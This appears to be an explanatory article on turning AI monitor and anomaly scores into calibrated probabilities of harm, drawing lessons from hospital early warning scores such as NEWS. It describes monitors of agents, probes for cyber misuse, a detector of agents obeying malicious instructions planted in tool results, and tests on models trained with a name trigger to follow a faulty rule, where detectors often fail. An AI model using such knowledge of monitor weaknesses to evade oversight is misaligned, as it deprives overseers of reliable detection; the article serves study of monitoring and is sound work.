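# Turning AI anomaly signals into calibrated probabilities of harm: lessons from hospital early warning scores

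## Hospital early warning scores and AI anomaly signals

Hospital staff compute an early warning score from a patient's vital signs, and sometimes other data, to flag patients who are likely to deteriorate soon. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use monitors that score how unusual or suspicious a deployed system's inputs, actions or internal states look. Both kinds of score rank cases by concern, but neither is a probability of harm. Converting a score into a probability takes data and assumptions that ranking does not need. Hospitals have worked on this conversion for longer than AI developers have, so their successes and mistakes are a natural source of guidance.

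### The National Early Warning Score

In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) trace these scores to research from the end of the twentieth century that documented adverse events and unnecessary deaths among hospital patients. "Deterioration" in this literature often means death or admission to intensive care. Staff reassess most inpatients every few hours, so hospitals compute the scores hundreds of millions of times a year. Gerry and colleagues think they are the most widely used type of clinical prediction model.

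UK hospitals have used early warning scores since the late 1990s, according to NIHR, a British funder of health research, but for years different hospitals used different scores. The Royal College of Physicians launched the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 as a single standard to replace them, and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2. The score uses six measurements that nurses already record, plus whether the patient needs extra oxygen. Each measurement scores 0 points within its healthy range and 1, 2 or 3 as it moves away from that range; extra oxygen adds 2. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains that the points reflect distance from normal. The designers used clinical opinion to adapt the weights from older scores.

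Take a patient with a mild fever who is breathing a little fast. The Royal College of Physicians' chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives these points:

| Measurement | This patient | Range worth 0 points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none (room air) | none | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 111–219 | 1 |
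| Pulse | 112 per minute | 51–90 | 2 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 36.1–38.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

No single measurement here scores 3, the score for an extreme value. The total triggers the alert, and the Royal College points out that a patient can reach a total of 12 without any extreme reading.

Each range of totals has a fixed response. At 5 or more, the nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment by a clinician competent in acute illness, and staff repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7 or more, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, including advanced airway management. Monitoring becomes continuous, and the team considers moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care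 unit. The patient in the table gets all of this. The college labels a total of 7 or more "high" clinical risk, but its charts don't give a percentage for that risk.

### What a monitor on an AI system can read

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that process and produce text in small pieces called tokens. Many now work as agents, calling software tools to run code, edit files or look things up. A monitor can use the text, the record of actions, or the activations, which are the internal numbers the network computes while processing an input.

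Monitoring text and actions usually means having another language model read them. OpenAI does this for its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After a session ends, a monitor reviews the agent's tool use and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. For long-running agents, OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause the work during the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

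*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running a second model over everything could double the compute needed, if the two models are comparably capable. Monitoring activations takes much less compute, because the original model has to produce them anyway. Google DeepMind has drawn on this research to put activation monitors into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users, when the monitor had one additional graphics processor to itself.

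### Anomaly scores and probes

An anomaly score measures how far an input or its activations lie from a reference set that the monitor's builders consider normal. They construct the score without examples of harm.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a monitor for agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. Such an agent can fail silently, stopping before the task is done with a polite sign-off and no error. At each step of a new run, the monitor measured how far the agent's activations lay from the average for a reference set of 64 successful runs. It scored the whole run by its least normal step. They set the alarm threshold at the level that only 10% of successful runs exceed, which roughly fixes the rate of false alarms among successful runs. Someone still has to check the alarms to find out what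 share of them are failures.

The result also depends on what goes into the reference set, as the scoring of oxygen in NEWS shows. Some patients, most of them with chronic lung disease, retain carbon dioxide, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88–92%. Under the original NEWS, such a patient could be on target and still score 5 points, 3 for low saturation and 2 for extra oxygen. Clinicians worried that staff would try to lower the score by giving more oxygen, which is dangerous for these patients. NEWS2 therefore has a second oxygen scale for them that treats 88–92% as normal.

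A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues trained one to detect cyber misuse, using more than a million labelled chunks of agent transcripts. Each chunk is one distinct request, action or explanation. A language model labelled chunks by working through a fixed set of policy questions, and left a chunk unlabelled when the possible answers led to different verdicts. The probe gives every token a harm score between 0 and 1. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign validation transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

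A harm score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and benign chunks equal weight in training, but ordinary traffic is presumably nowhere near half harmful, so a score of 0.5 should not be read as even odds of harm. There is even less reason to read anomaly scores as probabilities. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes detectors whose raw distances it rescales to run from 0 to 1. One version sets the 5th percentile of training distances to 0 and the 95th to 1, so a score of 0.9 gives a distance's position between those two percentiles rather than a probability of harm.

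In Naagarajan and Streif's experiments, a probe trained on labels did worse than the plain distance from successful runs. But anomaly scores perform inconsistently. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from another. They fitted detectors only on the correct-answer cases. Some detectors separated the two modes well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

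NEWS has features of both designs. It gives more points the further a measurement is from a healthy range, but clinicians decided which measurements to include and how heavily to weight each abnormality, drawing on their knowledge of what tends to go wrong.

### Measuring how well a score works

To assess a score, we first need to define the outcome, which is the event whose probability we want, along with its unit (a message, a session, a patient) and time window. Suppose the outcome is that a session leads to harm within a day, and a monitor watches 1,000 sessions.

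| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the outcome is in the monitored population, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The true-positive rate, called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of cases with the outcome that the monitor flags at a given threshold, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three-quarters of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the monitor flags only 5% of cases without the outcome.

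The true-positive and false-positive rates can stay the same when harm becomes rarer, because each describes a single column of the table. The positive predictive value uses both columns, so it falls even if those rates don't change. With 2 harmful sessions per 1,000 instead of 20, about 3% of the flags from the same monitor at the same threshold would be correct.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients who deteriorate. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* examined 264 such transfers and found that NEWS had been 5 or more before 62% of them and 7 or more before 46%, which are the true-positive rates at those two thresholds. A hospital that used a threshold of 7 instead of 5 would miss 43 more of these transfers. Data on transferred patients alone cannot show how many false alarms it would avoid.

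Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Naagarajan and Streif's activation distance had an AUROC of 0.787, so a failed run scored higher than a successful one in about 79% of random pairs.

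A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while an alarm with a tight limit on false positives depends on the few highest-scoring cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that predicts whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it has just read. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had required at least 40 such cases, so the paper labels the result under-supported. Still, a monitor that could catch even one such case in ten would be very unlikely to miss all 38.

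Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 10%, about 10% have the outcome. It is a separate property from discrimination. Divide every probability that a model produces by ten, and the ranking stays exactly as it was, AUROC included, while every number is now wrong. The calibration slope summarises one common fault. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks put too high and low ones too low; a slope above 1 means that they are too timid. (AI papers often call a threshold "calibrated" when its authors have chosen it to hit some false-positive rate, as Alfano and colleagues do. That is a different use of the word.)

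External validation means testing a score on people or systems other than those it was built on. Recalibration means adjusting the threshold, or the mapping from score to probability, for a new setting without rebuilding the score. Medical researchers have been lax about validation too. Gerry and colleagues found that 82% of validation analyses of early warning scores reported discrimination, but 15% reported calibration. Of the 34 scores whose development they reviewed, nine were described in enough detail to calculate an individual patient's risk.

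### From a score of 7 to a chance of harm

The Royal College's report includes figures for 2,003 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of those whose first score was 7 or 8, 13.3% died within 30 days, and 27% died, went to intensive care, or both, so the probability for the same scores doubles when the outcome includes intensive care. The probability also depends on the patients. *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology* reports that 49% of people in hospital with COVID-19 whose first NEWS2 was 7 or more died. The score bands do not match exactly, but even the sepsis patients in the top band, 9 to 20, had a death rate of only 27.6%. Among the COVID-19 patients who scored 0 to 2, 19% died, a higher share than among the sepsis patients at 7 or 8. Higher scores went with more deaths in both groups, but similar scores corresponded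 to very different probabilities of death.

An AI monitor's "99th percentile of strangeness" leaves even more open. It means that one case in a hundred from the normal reference set looks at least this strange, which is a false-positive rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged case is harmful is then

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

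With *f* at 1%, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 30% of harmful cases above the threshold, a flagged case has about a 3% chance of being harmful. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.03%. If harmful cases are no more anomalous than harmless ones, so that *t* is also 1%, a flag doesn't change the chance of harm. The reference set provides *f* but no information about *b* or *t*.

A ranking is enough for some purposes. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human review, because few of its alarms are correct when failures are rare, and a team with time to read fifty transcripts a day needs only the top fifty. But the team needs probabilities to judge whether fifty is too few, or whether the top case justifies interrupting a customer's work. At a 3% chance of harm, a check that would prevent the harm is worth making if the harm is more than about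 33 times as bad as the burden of the check; at 0.03%, the harm has to be about 3,300 times as bad. Probabilities can also be tested against outcomes. If a monitor assigns a 3% chance of harm to each of a thousand sessions, about thirty should be harmful, and an audit that finds three hundred shows that the probabilities are wrong.

To interpret "score 7" or "99th percentile" as "a 3% chance of harm", people need to know which harm is meant, per what unit and over what period. They also need to know how often cases with that harm reach the score, how often cases without it do, and how common the harm is among the cases now being monitored. Finally, they need some reason to think that the patients or AI systems behind those figures resemble the ones now being scored.

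## How early warning scores were derived and checked

### Points set by clinical judgement

Morgan, Williams and Wright introduced the first early warning score in 1997. It gave points for abnormal readings of five things that nurses could check at the bedside: systolic blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and consciousness. In a letter in The BMJ's *All rapid responses*, Wright and Morgan explain that they wanted to help inexperienced ward staff get an expert to the bedside of a patient whose readings looked wrong, not to predict outcomes. They thought simple bedside measurements couldn't predict how a critical illness would end, because too much else happens to the patient in the meantime.

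Evidence about outcomes came after the scores were designed. In 2001 Subbe, Kruger and colleagues, in *Validation of a modified Early Warning Score in medical admissions*, tested an adapted version, known as MEWS, on 673 emergency admissions to a district hospital in Wales. They call MEWS a "defined judgement", and they chose 5 as the critical score from previous experience. Patients with higher scores had worse outcomes. During 60 days of follow-up, 7.9% of those whose score never rose above 2 died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive or high-dependency care, compared with 30% of those who reached 5 or more.

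The points for single measurements matched risk less well. MEWS gives 2 points for a very low temperature and 2 for a high one. Patients who arrived cold were about six times as likely to come to harm as those with a normal temperature, while patients with a fever were at no higher risk (relative risk 0.9, confidence interval 0.2 to 3.8). Only 75 patients in the study came to harm, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the same 2 points stood for quite different risks.

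### From a curve of deaths to a table of points

With enough records, researchers can derive a score's points from death rates. Rothman, Rothman and Solinger (2013), in *Placing clinical variables on a common linear scale of empirically based risk*, used 42,302 admissions to a Florida hospital. For each heart rate at discharge, for example, they calculated the share of patients who were dead a year later and smoothed these death rates with a moving average. They then subtracted the lowest rate on the curve from each rate to get the "excess risk", the extra percentage points of mortality at a given heart rate compared with the safest one.

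The curve is U-shaped, with excess risk below 4 percentage points between 47 and 74 beats per minute and rising on either side. A designer can turn such a curve into a scoring table by choosing a step size and finding the heart rates at which the curve crosses each step. With steps of 5 percentage points, rounded down, rates from 47 to 74 score 0. A rate near 100, where Rothman and colleagues found a risk of more than 15%, scores 3, and very slow rates also score points. MEWS, however, gives 0 points to every rate from 51 to 100. NEWS follows the curve somewhat more closely because its zero band for pulse ends at 90.

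The points given to each vital sign value depend on the outcome used to derive them. Rothman and colleagues used deaths in the year after discharge because there were too few deaths in hospital to estimate a stable rate at each value. They also plotted in-hospital death rates against heart rate at admission, and this curve had a correlation of 0.92 with the one-year curve. But correlation measures only how similar the curves' shapes are, and in-hospital death rates were lower at every heart rate. The one-year curve can therefore show which heart rates are worse, but it doesn't give the chance of dying this week.

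### Cut-offs tuned to deaths

NEWS came from ViEWS, a cruder score that Smith, Prytherch and colleagues built in 2010. Their paper *The ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to discriminate patients* (2013) describes how they moved the cut-offs between bands by "trial and error" to make the total as good as possible at predicting death in hospital within 24 hours. Their database held 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 admissions to one hospital's medical assessment unit. Of these sets, 1,999 (1%) were followed by death within 24 hours.

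A Royal College of Physicians working group, which included Smith, then adjusted ViEWS by clinical opinion to produce NEWS. It did so partly because the database contained few extreme readings, and the group wanted every extreme reading to score 3 whether or not there were enough deaths to justify it. Data on deaths therefore shaped most of the bands in NEWS, and clinical judgement set those where there were too few deaths.

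Smith and colleagues tested NEWS on the database used to develop ViEWS and found an AUROC of 0.894 for death within 24 hours. This result partly reflects how well the score fits its own training data. The AUROC of 0.857 for unplanned admission to intensive care is a little more informative because nobody had tuned the cut-offs to that outcome, although the patients were the same.

### The oxygen change in NEWS2

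NEWS2's second oxygen scale, for patients who retain carbon dioxide, had a clear clinical rationale. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* (Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues, 2019) reports that the scale's thresholds had no published derivation. The Royal College's report identified no dataset behind them, but NHS England had nevertheless endorsed the revised score.

Pimentel and colleagues applied both versions to the records of 251,266 admissions at five hospitals and looked for deaths within 24 hours of each set of vital signs. They also applied the new oxygen scale to everyone, including patients who should never be scored on it, to see the effect of using it by mistake. The last two columns show what share of the readings followed by death scored 5 or more.

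| Patients | Admissions | AUROC, NEWS | AUROC, NEWS2 | Flagged at 5+, NEWS | Flagged at 5+, NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented carbon dioxide retention | 1,394 | 0.862 | 0.841 | 90.7% | 80.9% |
| At risk of it, by diagnosis | 48,898 | 0.881 | 0.860 | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| Not at risk | 202,094 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 72.0% | 73.5% |

The revised score ranked patients by risk less accurately than the original in the groups it was meant to help. Among patients with documented retention, the new scale at a threshold of 5 cut staff workload by about 11% but missed about 10% more of the readings that preceded a death. Among the larger at-risk group, it missed more of these readings and did not significantly reduce workload.

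The comparison by Pimentel and colleagues may understate the value of NEWS2. They identified the at-risk group from diagnosis codes, which include obesity and all chronic obstructive lung disease, so many of these patients may never have needed the lower oxygen target. The new scale was also meant to stop staff from giving dangerous amounts of oxygen, and a comparison of rankings in old records cannot detect that benefit. But this second point supports changing how staff respond to a low reading, which Pimentel and colleagues suggest doing while leaving the weights alone.

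The researchers had more than six million sets of vital signs but couldn't check calibration, because neither version of the score estimates an absolute risk that could be compared with the observed deaths.

### Regression and machine learning

Points exist because nurses once had to add them up on paper. Once a computer holds the readings, it can calculate a probability directly, most often by logistic regression:

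probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* is a measurement and each *b* is its weight, fitted to data from past patients. The intercept, *a*, sets the overall level of risk. If a patient's weighted measurements add up to 2, their risk is 12% with an intercept of −4 but 1.8% with an intercept of −6. The intercept doesn't change how patients rank against each other, so we can rank them using the weights alone, but we need the intercept as well to calculate a probability.

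Scores of this generation differ in how much of the formula users can see. The Rothman Index, a commercial score, was developed from the excess-risk curves. In their 2013 prototype, Rothman and colleagues added up the excess risks for heart rate, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) and twelve pass-or-fail nursing assessments. The average total was 7.5 for patients who went home and 36.3 for those who went to a hospice. One-year mortality was 5.5% in the first group and 84.3% in the second. Although each excess risk was a percentage, the total clearly was not. The product now in hospitals instead gives a score of 100 to a patient at minimum risk on every variable, and the score falls as the patient gets worse, as *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care* explains.

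Churpek and colleagues published eCART (electronic cardiac arrest risk triage) in 2014, deriving it statistically from US hospital records from 2008 to 2013. It is one of 34 newly developed scores in the systematic review by Gerry and colleagues. The review does not list the Epic Deterioration Index, which the US company Epic builds into its hospital records software. Gerry and colleagues left out scores not published in a peer-reviewed journal, and expected the methods behind them to be about as good as those behind the published scores, or possibly worse.

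### What the systematic review found

The published methods for developing and testing early warning scores were poor. Gerry and colleagues screened 13,171 references and kept 95 articles. Of these, 11 developed a score, 61 tested an existing score on other data, and 23 did both.

Readings were often missing, and studies usually handled this by dropping every record with a gap. This is harmless only if gaps occur at random, which they seldom do. Staff may skip a measurement because a patient looks well, or because the patient is too ill for anyone to stop and write it down. Dropping those records distorts the link between readings and outcomes. Gerry and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which only one study had used. In this method, the analyst fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results.

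Many studies also had too few patients who died or deteriorated. The recommended minimum for an external validation is 100 such patients, and preferably more than 200. A quarter of the validations had fewer than 35. These outcomes typically occur in 1–2% of cases, so reaching 100 takes 5,000 to 10,000 patients, but the median validation had 2,806.

Of the 23 scores that came from regression or machine learning, seven had published weights but no intercept, and another seven had no published weights. The other nine had a complete formula, although by another count in the review, 13 allow a prediction for an individual patient. Ten development teams also made a simplified version for practical use. They typically rounded the weights into points and gave no way to convert the points back into a risk, so some teams discarded a probability they already had.

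The few validations that checked calibration (13 of 84 in the abstract, 15 in the results) mostly used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which reduces the comparison to a single p-value without showing where the predictions are wrong or by how much. Four plotted predicted risk against observed risk, the method Gerry and colleagues recommend. Pimentel and colleagues had found that calibration can't be checked for NEWS and other whole-number scores until someone assigns a probability to each total.

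Gerry and colleagues rated all 95 articles at high risk of bias. The rating is strict because a study gets it by failing on any one of four things: its choice of patients, its measurements, its outcome or its analysis. All but two failed on analysis. A score with weak evidence behind it may still rank patients well. NEWS did so in Pimentel and colleagues' much larger study, though that study included the hospital whose patient data had been used to develop NEWS.

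### The reply from NEWS's supporters

Gerry and colleagues warned in their review that poor scores could have a "highly detrimental effect" on patients. In a letter to The BMJ, clinicians who support NEWS called this alarmist, with some justification, because the review documents bad methods but contains no direct evidence that patients were harmed. The clinicians also objected to the description of NEWS as a product of clinical consensus, since its designers had checked it against a large hospital database. Smith and colleagues' account partly supports both sides.

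Supporters of a standard early warning score mainly argue that it helps staff communicate and act. When every hospital uses the same scale, a nurse can say "seven" on the phone and a doctor who has never met the patient knows what to do. Staff need training only once, and junior nurses have an agreed basis for insisting that someone come. The score can serve these purposes without being a probability, or even the best available ranking. Morgan and Wright defended their 1997 score in a similar way, describing it as a trigger for bringing an experienced clinician to the bedside.

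This defence seems right within limits, but it is a claim about what staff do, which trials could settle and studies of AUROC can't. Researchers who ran two small trials in Cape Town wrote to The BMJ about the second. Nurses called for help for 2 of 45 patients with abnormal vital signs on wards using a modified early warning score, compared with 11 of 81 on wards with ordinary charts. The numbers are too small to show that the score did harm, and many of the nurses had missed part of the training, but the results don't show the expected benefit either. The defence also fails once anyone uses the score to decide how much a response is worth, because that decision requires a probability.

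### How far AI anomaly scores have come

One family of hospital scores closely resembles an AI anomaly score. In *Centile-based Early Warning Scores derived from statistical distributions of vital signs* (2011), Tarassenko, Clifton and colleagues deliberately based points on how rare a reading was, without using patient outcomes. They used 64,622 hours of bedside monitor data from 863 patients. They gave 3 points to a reading below the 1st centile or above the 99th, 2 points to any other reading below the 5th or above the 95th, and 1 point to any other reading below the 10th or above the 90th. They objected to tuning a score on deaths because patients whom staff rescue count as survivors, so the tuned score would rate those patients' readings as safe.

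Watkinson, Pimentel and colleagues (2018), in *Manual centile-based early warning scores derived from statistical distributions*, repeated the exercise with 301,644 sets of readings that nurses had taken by hand. The heart-rate bands show how the sources of the points differ:

| Points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS (judgement) | – | up to 40 | 41–50 | 51–100 | 101–110 | 111–129 | 130+ |
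| Centiles, bedside monitors | up to 50 | 51–58 | 59–63 | 64–104 | 105–112 | 113–127 | 128+ |
| Centiles, nurses' readings | up to 42 | 43–49 | 50–53 | 54–104 | 105–112 | 113–127 | 128+ |

On later patients from the same hospitals, the score from nurses' readings had an AUROC of 0.868 for death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within a day, compared with 0.867 for NEWS. The close match is encouraging for detecting trouble from unusualness alone, but it depended on NEWS's 2 points for extra oxygen, which Watkinson and colleagues had added separately from the centiles. Without those points, the score's AUROC was 0.836. A score built by the same method from bedside monitor data had an AUROC of only 0.808 on the same patients, mainly because its bands for breathing rate were different.

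AI anomaly scores have been built using the same steps that Tarassenko and colleagues took. Naagarajan and Streif's monitor has a reference set and a centile cut-off for its alarm. Subbe and colleagues compared MEWS with known failures, and Naagarajan and Streif did the same with their monitor's ranking, although the failures they used were unfinished tasks in a simulation.

The later steps are missing for AI anomaly signals, partly by design. Developers cannot tune an anomaly score's cut-offs or fit an intercept because they have no recorded harms. Probes do have labels, but a language model supplied those for Alfano and colleagues' probe. These labels are closer to the clinical opinion used to develop the first early warning scores than to the deaths used to develop ViEWS.

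The next step for an anomaly score would be to plot the frequency of harm against the score, like the curve for heart rate. This requires sessions with known outcomes. By the standard of 100 events for a validation, validating the score for a harm that follows one session in 10,000 would require about a million such sessions.

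## Why an unusual input or activation is not yet a harmful one

Every deployed AI system produces many examples of normal behaviour, which are all its builders need to create an anomaly score. But they can't compute a probability of harm from those examples alone, however good the detector is.

### Reference set, features and scoring rule

Building an anomaly score requires choosing a reference set of normal cases, some features and a scoring rule. The features are numbers extracted from each case, such as action counts, activations or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). The scoring rule turns a new case's features into a single number that measures how far the case is from the reference set.

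A common scoring rule is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the new case's list of features and *μ* is the average list in the reference set. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to departures in directions where normal cases vary little.

Suppose the features of an agent's session are its number of tool calls and its length in minutes. Normal sessions average 30 calls with a standard deviation of 10, and 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. Longer sessions have more calls, with a correlation of 0.8. Write *u* for calls minus 30 and *v* for minutes minus 20, and the formula becomes

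*D*² = (25*u*² − 80*uv* + 100*v*²) / 900

A session with 50 calls in 30 minutes has *u* = 20 and *v* = 10, so *D*² is about 4.4. A session with 50 calls in 10 minutes has *v* = −10, so *D*² is 40. Both sessions are two standard deviations from the average on each feature, but the second breaks the usual pattern. If normal sessions follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 11% of them score 4.4 or more, and about two in a billion score 40 or more. The second session is very unusual, but it may be either an agent copying a database at speed or a customer who has just moved to faster computers.

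Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance from a new case to the closest cases in the reference set instead of to the average. This works better when normal cases form several clusters. A variant called the local outlier factor compares how densely cases are packed around the new case with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features until each case is alone. Unusual cases take fewer splits to isolate, so the score is based on the average number of splits over many repetitions.

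The choice of features matters as much as the detection rule. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to learn features that separate dogs from cats. With larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But Li and colleagues had to look at the outliers to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

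### The argument from Bayes' rule

The probability that a case with score *s* is harmful is

P(harm | *s*) = *πf*₁(*s*) / (*πf*₁(*s*) + (1 − *π*)*f*₀(*s*))

This is the earlier formula for flagged cases, applied to a single score. The base rate is now *π*, *f*₁(*s*) is how often harmful cases score about *s*, and *f*₀(*s*) is how often harmless cases do. The argument against reading an anomaly score as a probability then goes as follows:

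1. The probability of harm at a given score depends on *π*, *f*₁ and *f*₀.
2. The reference set contains only cases taken to be harmless, so it provides an estimate of *f*₀ at most.
3. The same *f*₀ is compatible with any base rate and with any distribution of scores among harmful cases.
4. So the reference set alone does not determine the probability of harm.

Suppose 1% of harmless sessions fall in the top band of scores and 1 session in 1,000 is harmful. The chance that a session in that band is harmful depends on what share of harmful sessions fall there, which the reference set does not show. If half of them do, the chance is 4.8%. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the chance is 0.01%, a tenth of the base rate, so a high score is evidence against harm.

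People who treat unusual cases as suspect are often assuming a form for *f*₁ without noticing. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that many classic detection methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the feature space. Under that assumption, anomalies are relatively common exactly where normal cases are rare. This is a reasonable guess when nothing else is available. But people write harmful requests in ordinary words, so there is little reason to expect those requests to be spread evenly, and the assumption doesn't determine *π* anyway.

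A better objection is that developers also have unlabelled live traffic. Suppose 1% of reference sessions exceed some threshold but 3% of live sessions do. Then at least two-thirds of the live sessions above the threshold come from something the reference set doesn't represent. Some of the detectors described below use this information. But the excess could come from an attack, a software update or a new group of customers, and someone has to read some of the sessions to find out which.

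### A rare language and a routine payment

A harmless question in Faroese about hoof rot in sheep can get a very high anomaly score if the reference set is almost all English. Enough such requests make a flag much less likely to be correct. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and 0.1% of the reference set exceeds the threshold. If half of the harmful sessions exceed it, there are 50 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so a flag has a 4.8% chance of being correct. If 2,000 of the harmless sessions are in languages missing from the reference set and all of them exceed the threshold, that chance falls to 1.6%. Premise 2 is therefore too strong, because the reference set provides *f*₀ only if it covers the full variety of harmless use.

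Hospitals have a similar problem. *Early warning score adjusted for age* notes that NEWS and the centile-based scores don't account for how normal vital signs change with age. A reading that is unusual among all patients may be ordinary for an 85-year-old.

In the second case, an agent that processes invoices pays a fraudulent one. The tool and the amount are usual, and the only thing wrong is that the supplier doesn't exist. If the monitor's features don't include that fact, harmful and harmless payments have the same distribution of scores (*f*₁ = *f*₀), and the formula returns the base rate at every score. Adding reference data or moving the threshold doesn't help.

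Activations might help if the agent is party to the fraud, because its internal computation could differ even when its actions don't.

### Looking for unusual reasons

Researchers call this idea mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces "for unusual reasons". The detector's builders have trusted inputs, on which they assume the model behaves normally, and must classify untrusted inputs without any labelled anomalies. In principle this handles both cases above, since the farmer gets an answer for the usual reasons and the fraudulent payment happens for unusual ones. Jenner acknowledges that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted formal definition.

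One test of this idea uses the "quirky" models that Johnston and colleagues trained to follow a faulty rule for some names. In earlier work by the research group EleutherAI, the name Alice marked every normal prompt and Bob marked every quirky one. Detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could have done so just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors on the easiest quarter of questions with four of the normal names, and tested them on the hardest quarter with twelve unseen names of each kind. This made the normal test cases somewhat unusual too, so the test is more realistic.

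The table gives the average AUROC over all their detectors, with the best detector in brackets, for two language models of similar size.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 (0.976) | 0.971 (1.000) |
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 (0.952) | 0.524 (0.583) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 (0.957) | 0.529 (0.558) |
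| Science questions | 0.524 (0.642) | 0.415 (0.572) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

The detectors caught the faulty rule well in arithmetic but inconsistently elsewhere. The figures in brackets overstate how well they would do in practice, because nobody can pick the best detector without knowing which cases are quirky. Llama's low figures on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks don't show that the detectors failed, because the model hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the average detector was still close to guessing. In an update on these experiments, EleutherAI concluded that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without its methods reliably detecting it, and gave further work on those methods a lower priority.

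The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so Johnston and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for questions on which the normal and faulty rules agree. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.828 on those questions and 0.790 on questions where the rules disagree. The detector was therefore no worse at flagging the faulty rule when it caused no error. A detector of unusual mechanisms should flag these cases, but every one of those flags would be a false alarm in a monitor for wrong answers.

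### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a newer method that compares changes in loss instead of activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how much each change raises or lowers the model's loss on an input. The loss here measures how improbable the model's original output is after the change. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. A new input's score is its average correlation with a set of trusted inputs, and a low score suggests that the model is using different mechanisms to process it.

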